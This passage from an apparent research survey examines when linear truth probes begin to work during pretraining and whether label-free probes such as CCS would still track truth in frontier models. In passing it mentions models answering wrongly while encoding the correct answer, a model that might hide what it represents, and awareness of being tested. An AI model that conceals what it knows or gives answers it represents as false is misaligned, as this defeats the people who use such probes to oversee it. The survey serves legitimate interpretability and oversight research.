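In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Ying and colleagues' labelled probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on every kind of truth, but their plots show true and false statements mixed together along the directions of greatest variance. PCA on single statements would therefore have failed on this large, tuned model. Contrast pairs might have done better, but Ying and colleagues did not test them.

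## When does the truth signal appear during pretraining?

Probes trained with labels start to separate true from false statements early in pretraining and keep improving for most of it. No published study appears to have fitted a label-free probe at successive checkpoints, so it is unknown when one would start to work.

Before training, a model's weights are random and its activations hold almost no usable truth signal. Bao and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitting four kinds of labelled probe at layer 12 on statements about animals. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and for a support vector machine (another linear classifier), 0.52 for a small neural network and 0.58 for difference-in-means. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. A random network still passes on some information about which words a statement contains, so the near-chance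 scores suggest that vocabulary alone doesn't reveal which statements are true. However, the control covers only one topic.

### Why predicting text might require tracking truth

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, which doesn't obviously require judging whether a statement is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that judging truth helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can predict the second one better.

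Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event was presented as having happened. About 2.1 per cent of the events were marked as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would be if the false labels were spread at random. An accurate report that a meeting did not take place also counts as "false" under this scheme, so the clustering is only indirect evidence about false statements.

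### A one-layer model that detects false statements

Ravfogel and colleagues built a very small model to show how a truth direction could arise. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. The model can therefore use a wrong first attribute as a sign that the second is also random.

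When there are many possible attributes, using this clue lowers the average prediction loss on the second attribute by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

Knowing whether an example is true can reduce a model's loss by at most 1 bit when half of the examples are true, but by only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Guessing among 512 attributes gives a loss of 9 bits, and memorising the facts removes nearly all of it. This larger reduction probably explains why the model learns the facts first.

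The model has a single attention layer, which adds up contributions from the tokens so far. After training, "France" contributes its predicted attribute, Paris, and subtracts itself. An attribute does the reverse, so "Rome" contributes its subject, Italy, and subtracts itself. Write $u$ for directions that stand for output words and $e$ for directions that stand for input words. If all these contributions have a strength of 1, their sum for the false pair is

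$$r(\text{France, Rome}) = u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}} + e_{\text{Italy}} - e_{\text{France}}$$

For "France, Paris", everything cancels and the sum is zero.

A linear probe can't use this difference yet. The vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any linear score therefore gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false ones, so no threshold can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

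Normalisation, which rescales every vector to the same length, makes true and false pairs linearly separable. At the attribute token, the vector also contains the token itself and a marker for its position, each with length 1. The attention layer averages over two tokens, which halves the four leftover terms of a false pair. The squared length is therefore 2 for a true pair and $2 + 4 \times (1/2)^2 = 3$ for a false one. Dividing by the length shrinks the position marker from 1 to $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ for true pairs and $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$ for false ones, so a probe can separate them with a threshold between these two values. A similar rescaling at the next token makes the model predict the second attribute with more confidence after a true pair, which is how tracking truth improves its predictions.

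### Facts first, truth later

In a less restricted version, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights, using 512 subjects and making 99 per cent of the examples true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. For thousands more batches, it predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was wrong. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a probe trained on labelled examples abruptly began to separate true from false. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was wrong.

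A higher share of true examples delayed the truth signal, as expected if a smaller reward slows learning. The signal still appeared when 99.9 per cent of examples were true, but not when all were. In that case, the model can learn to ignore the first pair because it never helps with the second.

The same order appeared in small transformers trained on sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. The training text paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the experiment shows that such text is enough to produce a truth signal, not that ordinary text produces it in this way. In a one-layer model, probe accuracy rose early, dipped and then rose again.

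Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving its activations along the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. The model could be imitating the errors in its prompt for other reasons, but the intervention suggests that the truth direction contributes to this drop.

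### Pythia-6.9B from start to finish

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, which has public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Each prompt consisted of four CounterFact statements, the first three of which were either all true or all false. They used a probe trained on labelled examples to classify the prompts as one or the other. The entropy gap in the table measures how much more uncertain the model's prediction of the final word was after false statements than after true ones.

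| Phase | Training step | Final word recalled | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| | 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| | 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| | 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| | 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| Late | 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| | 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.565 | 0.783 |
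| | 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The probe results in Pythia only weakly match those in the small model. In the small model, the truth signal appeared long after memorisation was complete, but in Pythia it rose along with recall. At step 20,000, recall had reached 75 per cent of its final value, and the probe's AUROC had risen 77 per cent of the way from chance to its final value.

The entropy gap fits the two-phase account better. Between steps 80,000 and 143,000, it grew by 24 per cent while recall grew by 6 per cent. So the model's reaction to false context kept strengthening after it had learned most of the facts, even though the probe improved little. Ravfogel and colleagues think the phases overlap because a real model is trained on new facts throughout, whereas the small model was trained on the same few hundred repeatedly.

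The Pythia experiments also gave no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal. The signal built up gradually over many layers, so the mechanism in the one-layer model is at best one of several. The probe scores are also noisy, so small changes between checkpoints mean little. The untrained model scored 0.383 when it should have scored about 0.5, and the AUROC fell by 0.05 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering.

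### OLMo-3 and the later stages of pretraining

Wu and Wei applied their last-token truth probe to checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models. Pretraining has a long first stage on general text, followed by shorter stages that include mid-training and training on long documents. The table shows probe error (1 minus AUROC) with a million labels.

| | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
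| First checkpoint tested | 0.286 (10,000 steps) | 0.177 (15,000 steps) |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | Not reported |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

The truth signal appears very early. The first 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, taken less than 1 per cent of the way through stage 1, already had an AUROC of 0.71. Gains were slower over the rest of the stage. Judging by the first and last checkpoints, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the error by about 0.91 in both models. Doubling the model's size reduces the error more, multiplying the last-token error of the released OLMo-3 models by 0.82.

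Stage 2 had a much larger effect for its length. On the smaller model, it took 3 per cent as many steps as stage 1 but cut the error by 30 per cent. The larger model's error also fell by 30 per cent between the end of stage 1 and the released version. Mid-training data often include questions with answers and examples of instructions, so these stages may have made the model more familiar with the probe's conversational format as well as teaching it new facts. These two effects are hard to separate, as they are in instruction tuning. Mid-training also means that a "base model" may already have had some of the training that makes truth easier to read.

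Much of the improvement in stage 1 could come from the model learning more facts. In the earlier calculation, which treats probe error as a result of missing facts, the fall from 0.286 to 0.151 corresponds to the model knowing 45 per cent of the facts instead of 24 per cent. Wu and Wei's obscure facts are good for measuring what a model has learned, but common facts would be better for showing when truth becomes prominent, because the model would know them at more checkpoints.

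Easy statements pose a different problem because labelled probes stop improving on them long before training ends. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) showed this with moral content instead of truth. The probes had to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, their accuracy reached about 95 per cent by step 4,000 and then stayed almost flat until the last checkpoint, at step 36,000.

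To detect further change, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60 per cent. The wider the gap between the two classes, the more noise is needed. Noise tolerance is more relevant than accuracy to a label-free probe, but it still doesn't compare the truth feature with other features the probe could find instead. The noise must also be scaled to the size of the activations, which grew about eightfold from early to late layers. After this correction, much of the apparent change late in training disappeared.

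### What is true and what sounds true

Models' answers can change much more abruptly during pretraining than the fairly smooth improvement in the labelled results suggests. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that OLMo-3 models repeatedly switch between following what is true and what sounds true.

The prompts first showed the model a few labelled claims whose truth is obvious, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The labelled examples fit both "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", so only the model's answers to the test claims show which rule it follows. Performance rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

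Such swings can be very fast. In another of their tests, the answers to the example sums happened to count upwards (1, 2, 3), and the model had to calculate the next answer instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 after 2.19 trillion and 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Wu and Wei used only five checkpoints from stage 1 of this model, so they could easily have missed such changes.

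Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets was stable, so the checkpoints weren't generally faulty. The swings remained when they measured the probabilities of the answers instead of counting correct ones. One further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that simple and more general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. Larger models switched less on easy tasks but still switched on harder ones.

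A small change in the relative strength of truth and plausibility between checkpoints can completely change a label-free probe's result, but it affects a labelled probe less. In the earlier model with two features, suppose that truth and plausibility are unrelated in the data, and that their strengths are 1.00 and 0.90 at one checkpoint and 0.95 and 1.00 at the next. A labelled probe's accuracy would fall from 84 to 83 per cent, but the top-component method's would fall from 84 to 50 per cent because it now follows plausibility. On simple statements about cities, where truth and plausibility nearly coincide, the switch might not noticeably affect accuracy.

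Wen and colleagues measured answers and didn't use probes, so it is unknown whether the activations change like this. A model could represent truth and plausibility equally strongly throughout and only change which one it uses to answer. Mallen and colleagues' models answered wrongly for Bob while still encoding the correct answer, which shows that a model's answers can differ from what its activations encode. Fitting CCS, the top-component method and a labelled probe at checkpoints before and after a switch would settle the question, and the OLMo-3 checkpoints are public.

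If the prominence of truth fluctuates during training, this would also complicate comparisons between model sizes. Each released base model comes from one point in training, so a label-free probe might do worse on a larger model just because training stopped at an unfavourable moment. Testing several late checkpoints of each model would show how much of the unevenness across sizes comes from these fluctuations.

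## What do these trends predict for frontier models?

If the trends continue, a labelled probe on a trillion-parameter model would classify simple factual statements very well. How well a label-free probe would do is much less certain, because it could either improve or stop tracking truth while the labelled trend continues.

### Extending the size law

The size law that Wu and Wei fitted to Qwen2.5 covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, or 1,000 billion, it gives a CC++ error of

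$$E(1000) = 0.147 \times 1000^{-0.216} \approx 0.033$$

That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.944 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The seven measured models scatter around the fitted line, and this scatter alone means the error could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.05. Going from 72 billion to a trillion parameters is a 14-fold step. Wu and Wei tested steps of up to 24-fold by fitting the law to models with at most 3 billion parameters and predicting the error of the two largest. The median miss was 0.010, which is good but would be nearly a third of the error predicted at a trillion parameters.

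The calculation assumes that a frontier model's family has the same slope as Qwen2.5. The other families' slopes give very different results:

| Family | Largest model measured | CC++ error at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 0.008 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 0.033 |
| OLMo 3 | 32B | 0.046 |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0.052 |

The lowest figure comes from extrapolating more than 100-fold, so it is one of the least reliable, and it may also be unreachable. Under the law, the error can fall towards zero, but if 1 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect probe has an error of 0.01. Wu and Wei found no sign of such a limit on Qwen2.5, although its errors on truth are still above 0.05 at 72 billion parameters.

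The law also comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, so its active parameter count is smaller than its total. Wu and Wei applied the last-token probe to a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and got an error of 0.044. The Qwen3.5 line gives 0.028 for a dense model with 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion, so the model performed like a dense one with about 13 billion. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, performed like a dense one with about 15 billion.

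If a trillion-parameter model with 32 billion active parameters falls at a similar point between its active and total parameter counts, it would perform like a dense model with roughly 260 to 390 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 law would then predict an error of about 0.04. This estimate is based on only two models, and the largest of the five mixture-of-experts models that Wu and Wei tested, Kimi-Linear with 48 billion parameters, had the highest error (0.092).

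Using base models probably makes the prediction slightly pessimistic, at least for Qwen2.5. With the last-token probe and 100,000 labels, the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.30 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.27 for the base models, so tuning helped a little more at larger sizes.

The restriction to simple facts matters more. People will want to know whether a frontier model believes that a proof is correct or a plan is safe, and nobody has shown that such judgements follow the same law. Another of Wu and Wei's tasks is to judge whether content breaks a policy clause. On Gemma 4, each doubling of model size cut the error on that task by only 3 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for facts. Noisier labels may explain part of the difference.

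### Why label-free probes might keep working

In 2022, Collin Burns made the optimistic case that CCS might help align models far more capable than people. A label-free method doesn't depend on human judgement, so he thought that success on questions people can check would be some evidence of success on questions they can't. He assumed that the model doesn't actively hide what it represents.

Burns's argument starts from text prediction. Suppose someone gives a very capable model a list of questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer. The model should predict that the next answer will also be correct, and to do so it has to infer that the writer is reliable. Burns concluded that such a model would represent whether a statement is true, even when no human knows. He put the chance of this at 75 to 80 per cent, mostly because he expected that developers could prompt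 or adjust a model to do it.

The model would also represent what a human would say, but Burns expected only a handful of such truth-like features. One could find the first with CCS, then search for others with low loss that are uncorrelated with it. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one of eight candidates, and ten are enough for 1,024. Burns hoped to supply these facts without labels. On a question too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50 per cent, while the feature for the model's own belief should give one closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

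Some of these premises have more support than others. Ravfogel and colleagues' findings from small models support the idea that predicting text can reward a model for tracking truth. Marks and Tegmark found a more general truth direction in larger LLaMA-2 models, though only for statements that people can easily check.

The expectation that there would be few candidates has held up less well. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy CCS's consistency requirement, so there could be very many. Suppose a model's knowledge falls into 30 groups of facts, each with its own direction that separates true statements from their negations. Adding the 30 directions gives a probe for truth. Reversing one of them gives a probe that is just as consistent and confident but wrong about that group. There are $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion,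 and singling one out takes 30 yes-or-no facts instead of ten. This matters less the more a model represents truth along a single shared direction.

Finding further candidates is also harder than finding new directions. Fabien Roger's twenty CCS directions on UnifiedQA probably each captured part of the same signal, so researchers need to look for probes that give different answers.

Confidence is a doubtful way to separate human opinion from knowledge, because people hold confident opinions on questions that nobody can answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, no method they tested reliably gave accurate, confident scores to the arithmetic and less confident scores to the opinions.

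### Weak labels instead of none

A year later, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on the answers of weaker ones, to imitate people supervising a model that knows more than they do. The strong models could outperform the models that supervised them, but plain fine-tuning left them far short of their full ability. With an extra loss that rewarded confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

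One explanation is that the strong model already represents the task clearly, so poor labels only have to elicit it. The OpenAI team examined this with linear probes and found that a probe fitted with correct labels did worse than full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning the model on the weak labels before fitting the probe with correct ones raised accuracy to 78 per cent, which closed 60 per cent of that gap. Training on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, had made the correct answer easier to read with a linear probe.

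The team described this as an increase in the concept's salience, which they measured by how well a linear probe could read it. The final probe used correct labels, so for label-free probes the result is better described as a higher supervised ceiling. The experiment didn't test whether the concept had become more prominent than other features. A label-free probe on the same model might have found the weak teacher's typical errors instead.

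Later work supports the premise that the strong model must already have the relevant feature. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that students beat their weak teachers on all but four datasets, where the models were already almost perfect. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) followed models through pretraining, using two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. The accuracy of a probe trained with labels on the last layer and the accuracy of models trained on weak labels both rose sharply at first and then levelled off. Many abilities follow that curve, so the match is only weak evidence that one causes the other. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theory in which weak labels draw out features the strong model already has, but the theory covers only two-layer networks.

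Even a poor teacher supplies information that a label-free probe lacks. Suppose a teacher labels statements correctly 60 per cent of the time and makes random mistakes. A difference-in-means probe trained on its labels keeps a fifth of the truth signal (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2), while the signal from an unrelated opinion averages out, however strong it is. Success with weak labels therefore doesn't show that a method would work without labels. The advantage of weak labels disappears if the teacher's mistakes correlate with the opinion, as human mistakes often do.

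### How the ceiling could rise while label-free accuracy falls

A more capable model should represent many things besides truth more sharply, including what people believe, what a character in the prompt thinks and whether the prompt looks like a test. The earlier two-feature model illustrates the possible effect. Converting the errors from the Qwen2.5 law into strengths gives truth a strength of about 1.11 at 72 billion parameters and 1.30 at a trillion. Suppose an unrelated opinion has a strength of 1.00 in the smaller model.

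| | Truth | Opinion | Labelled probe | Top-component method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters | 1.11 | 1.00 | 87% | 87% |
| One trillion, opinion 20% stronger | 1.30 | 1.20 | 90% | 90% |
| One trillion, opinion 40% stronger | 1.30 | 1.40 | 90% | 50% |

The labelled probe scores 90 per cent at a trillion parameters in both cases, so Wu and Wei's law can't distinguish them.

Another of Wu and Wei's datasets, which matches harmful requests with harmless ones, allows a rough check on whether other features grow faster than truth. On Qwen2.5, the fitted errors imply that harm stays about one and a half times as strong as truth as models grow. Harm's strength rises from about 1.0 in the smallest model to 1.7 in the largest, and truth's from 0.7 to 1.1. The labelled error falls faster for harm, with each doubling of model size multiplying it by 0.75, compared with 0.86 for facts. This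 is because the harm error is already close to zero in the larger models, where a small gain in strength produces a large relative fall in error.

This estimate is weak evidence because it compares two different datasets and assumes that the probes' scores are normally distributed. It suggests that other features needn't grow faster than truth as models get larger, in which case the recovered share would stay roughly constant. The trends for evaluation awareness conflict, so they don't settle the question, and there seem to be no measurements across model sizes for a character's opinion.

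Testing label-free probes on much larger models would provide the best evidence, but most published tests of truth probes use models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Maiya and colleagues tested models with up to 123 billion parameters, though half of their main datasets concern text quality rather than truth. Developers could run such probes on their own frontier models, whose activations outsiders usually can't access.

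### Models that reason at length

Burns's argument was about models that learn to predict human text, but developers also use reinforcement learning to encourage many frontier models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Burns already worried that a model could have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences, like the game-playing system MuZero. Heavy reinforcement learning might make this disconnect more likely.

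*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's activations change while it reasons. The paper tests QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replace the usual terms. For instance, "attack" could mean picking up a block. QwQ solved 96 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the disguised ones, typically after 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved none of the disguised ones.

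Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the puzzles with 15 sets of replacement words and recorded the activations for each action word at regular intervals. Activations for words with the same role in different sets became more similar as the reasoning went on, levelling off at about 7,000 tokens. This change appears to help the model, since accuracy rose to as much as 43 per cent when the researchers inserted activations from late in successful runs into the early part of new ones.

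Reinforcement learning seems to change the activations indirectly, by leading the model to write long text that changes them. QwQ's base model showed nearly the same change when it read QwQ's reasoning, only slightly more slowly.

The study gives a reason to doubt that a probe fitted on short statements will work deep into a chain of reasoning, although it didn't probe for truth. If the activation for "attack" changes over thousands of tokens, the activation for a claim about attacking probably changes too. A truth direction could still stay fixed while these activations change. Testing one probe at several points in the reasoning would show whether the direction stays fixed.

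### Are one layer and one token enough?

For short statements, probing one token at one layer comes closer to being enough as models grow. On Qwen2.5, the last-token probe's error falls faster with model size than CC++'s, and extrapolating both trends to a trillion parameters gives an error of about 0.03 for each. When labels are available, the choice of layer also matters less in larger models. With 100,000 labels, the best layer's error was 0.084 lower than the last layer's in the smallest model, but only 0.018 lower in the largest.

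However, the best layer in Wu and Wei's study was deeper than in Vicidomini's smaller models. Its relative depth was between 0.64 and 0.80 at every model size, and in the 72-billion-parameter model it was layer 64 of 80. Averaging over relative depths of 0.4 to 0.6, which seemed a reasonable compromise for simple statements, would miss it. Wu and Wei use more obscure facts and probe a chat-template token after the statement, and either might explain the difference. A label-free study of a frontier model should therefore include later layers too.

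Tokens before the last one also contain useful information. On the 32-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei compared a probe that learned how to weight the last 64 tokens with one that used only the last token. With 10,000 labels, the 64-token probe's error was 0.025 lower. The difference shrank to 0.008 with a million labels, and with only 100 the last-token probe did better.

When a model reasons at length before answering, it is unclear where to place the contrast pair. Suppose the question is whether 391 is prime. If "Yes" and "No" come straight after the question, the model may not yet have factored 391 into 17 × 23. If they come after correct reasoning, "No" is true but also matches the conclusion in the text. Exactly one member of each pair matches the conclusion, so CCS could learn to detect that match instead of truth. Truth and agreement with the conclusion differ only when the reasoning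 reaches a wrong answer, which is when people would most want the probe to work. Probing only after the reasoning is probably not enough.

### What each case predicts

Both the optimistic and the pessimistic case allow label-free probes to do well on plain facts, where human belief and truth almost always coincide. They make different predictions for these tests on a larger model:

| Test | If truth stays the most prominent feature | If competing features outgrow truth |
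|---|---|---|
| An unrelated opinion in the prompt | The recovered share stays level or rises | The recovered share falls, even if the ceiling rises |
| Repeated CCS fits with new starting weights | Most fits give the same answers | The fits split into groups that disagree |
| Facts that contradict a common belief | The probe follows the facts | The probe follows the belief |
| Questions that no human could answer when the model was trained | One confident feature, and an uncertain one for human opinion | Several confident features that disagree |
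| Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer | The probe indicates the right answer | The probe agrees with the conclusion |

The fourth test needs questions whose answers became known only after the model's training, such as the results of new experiments. Researchers would also have to show that the model can work out the answers, because otherwise a failed probe wouldn't be evidence about salience. The first test is the easiest to run today, because several open model families come in enough sizes to check whether a fall in the recovered share is a trend or is specific to one model.
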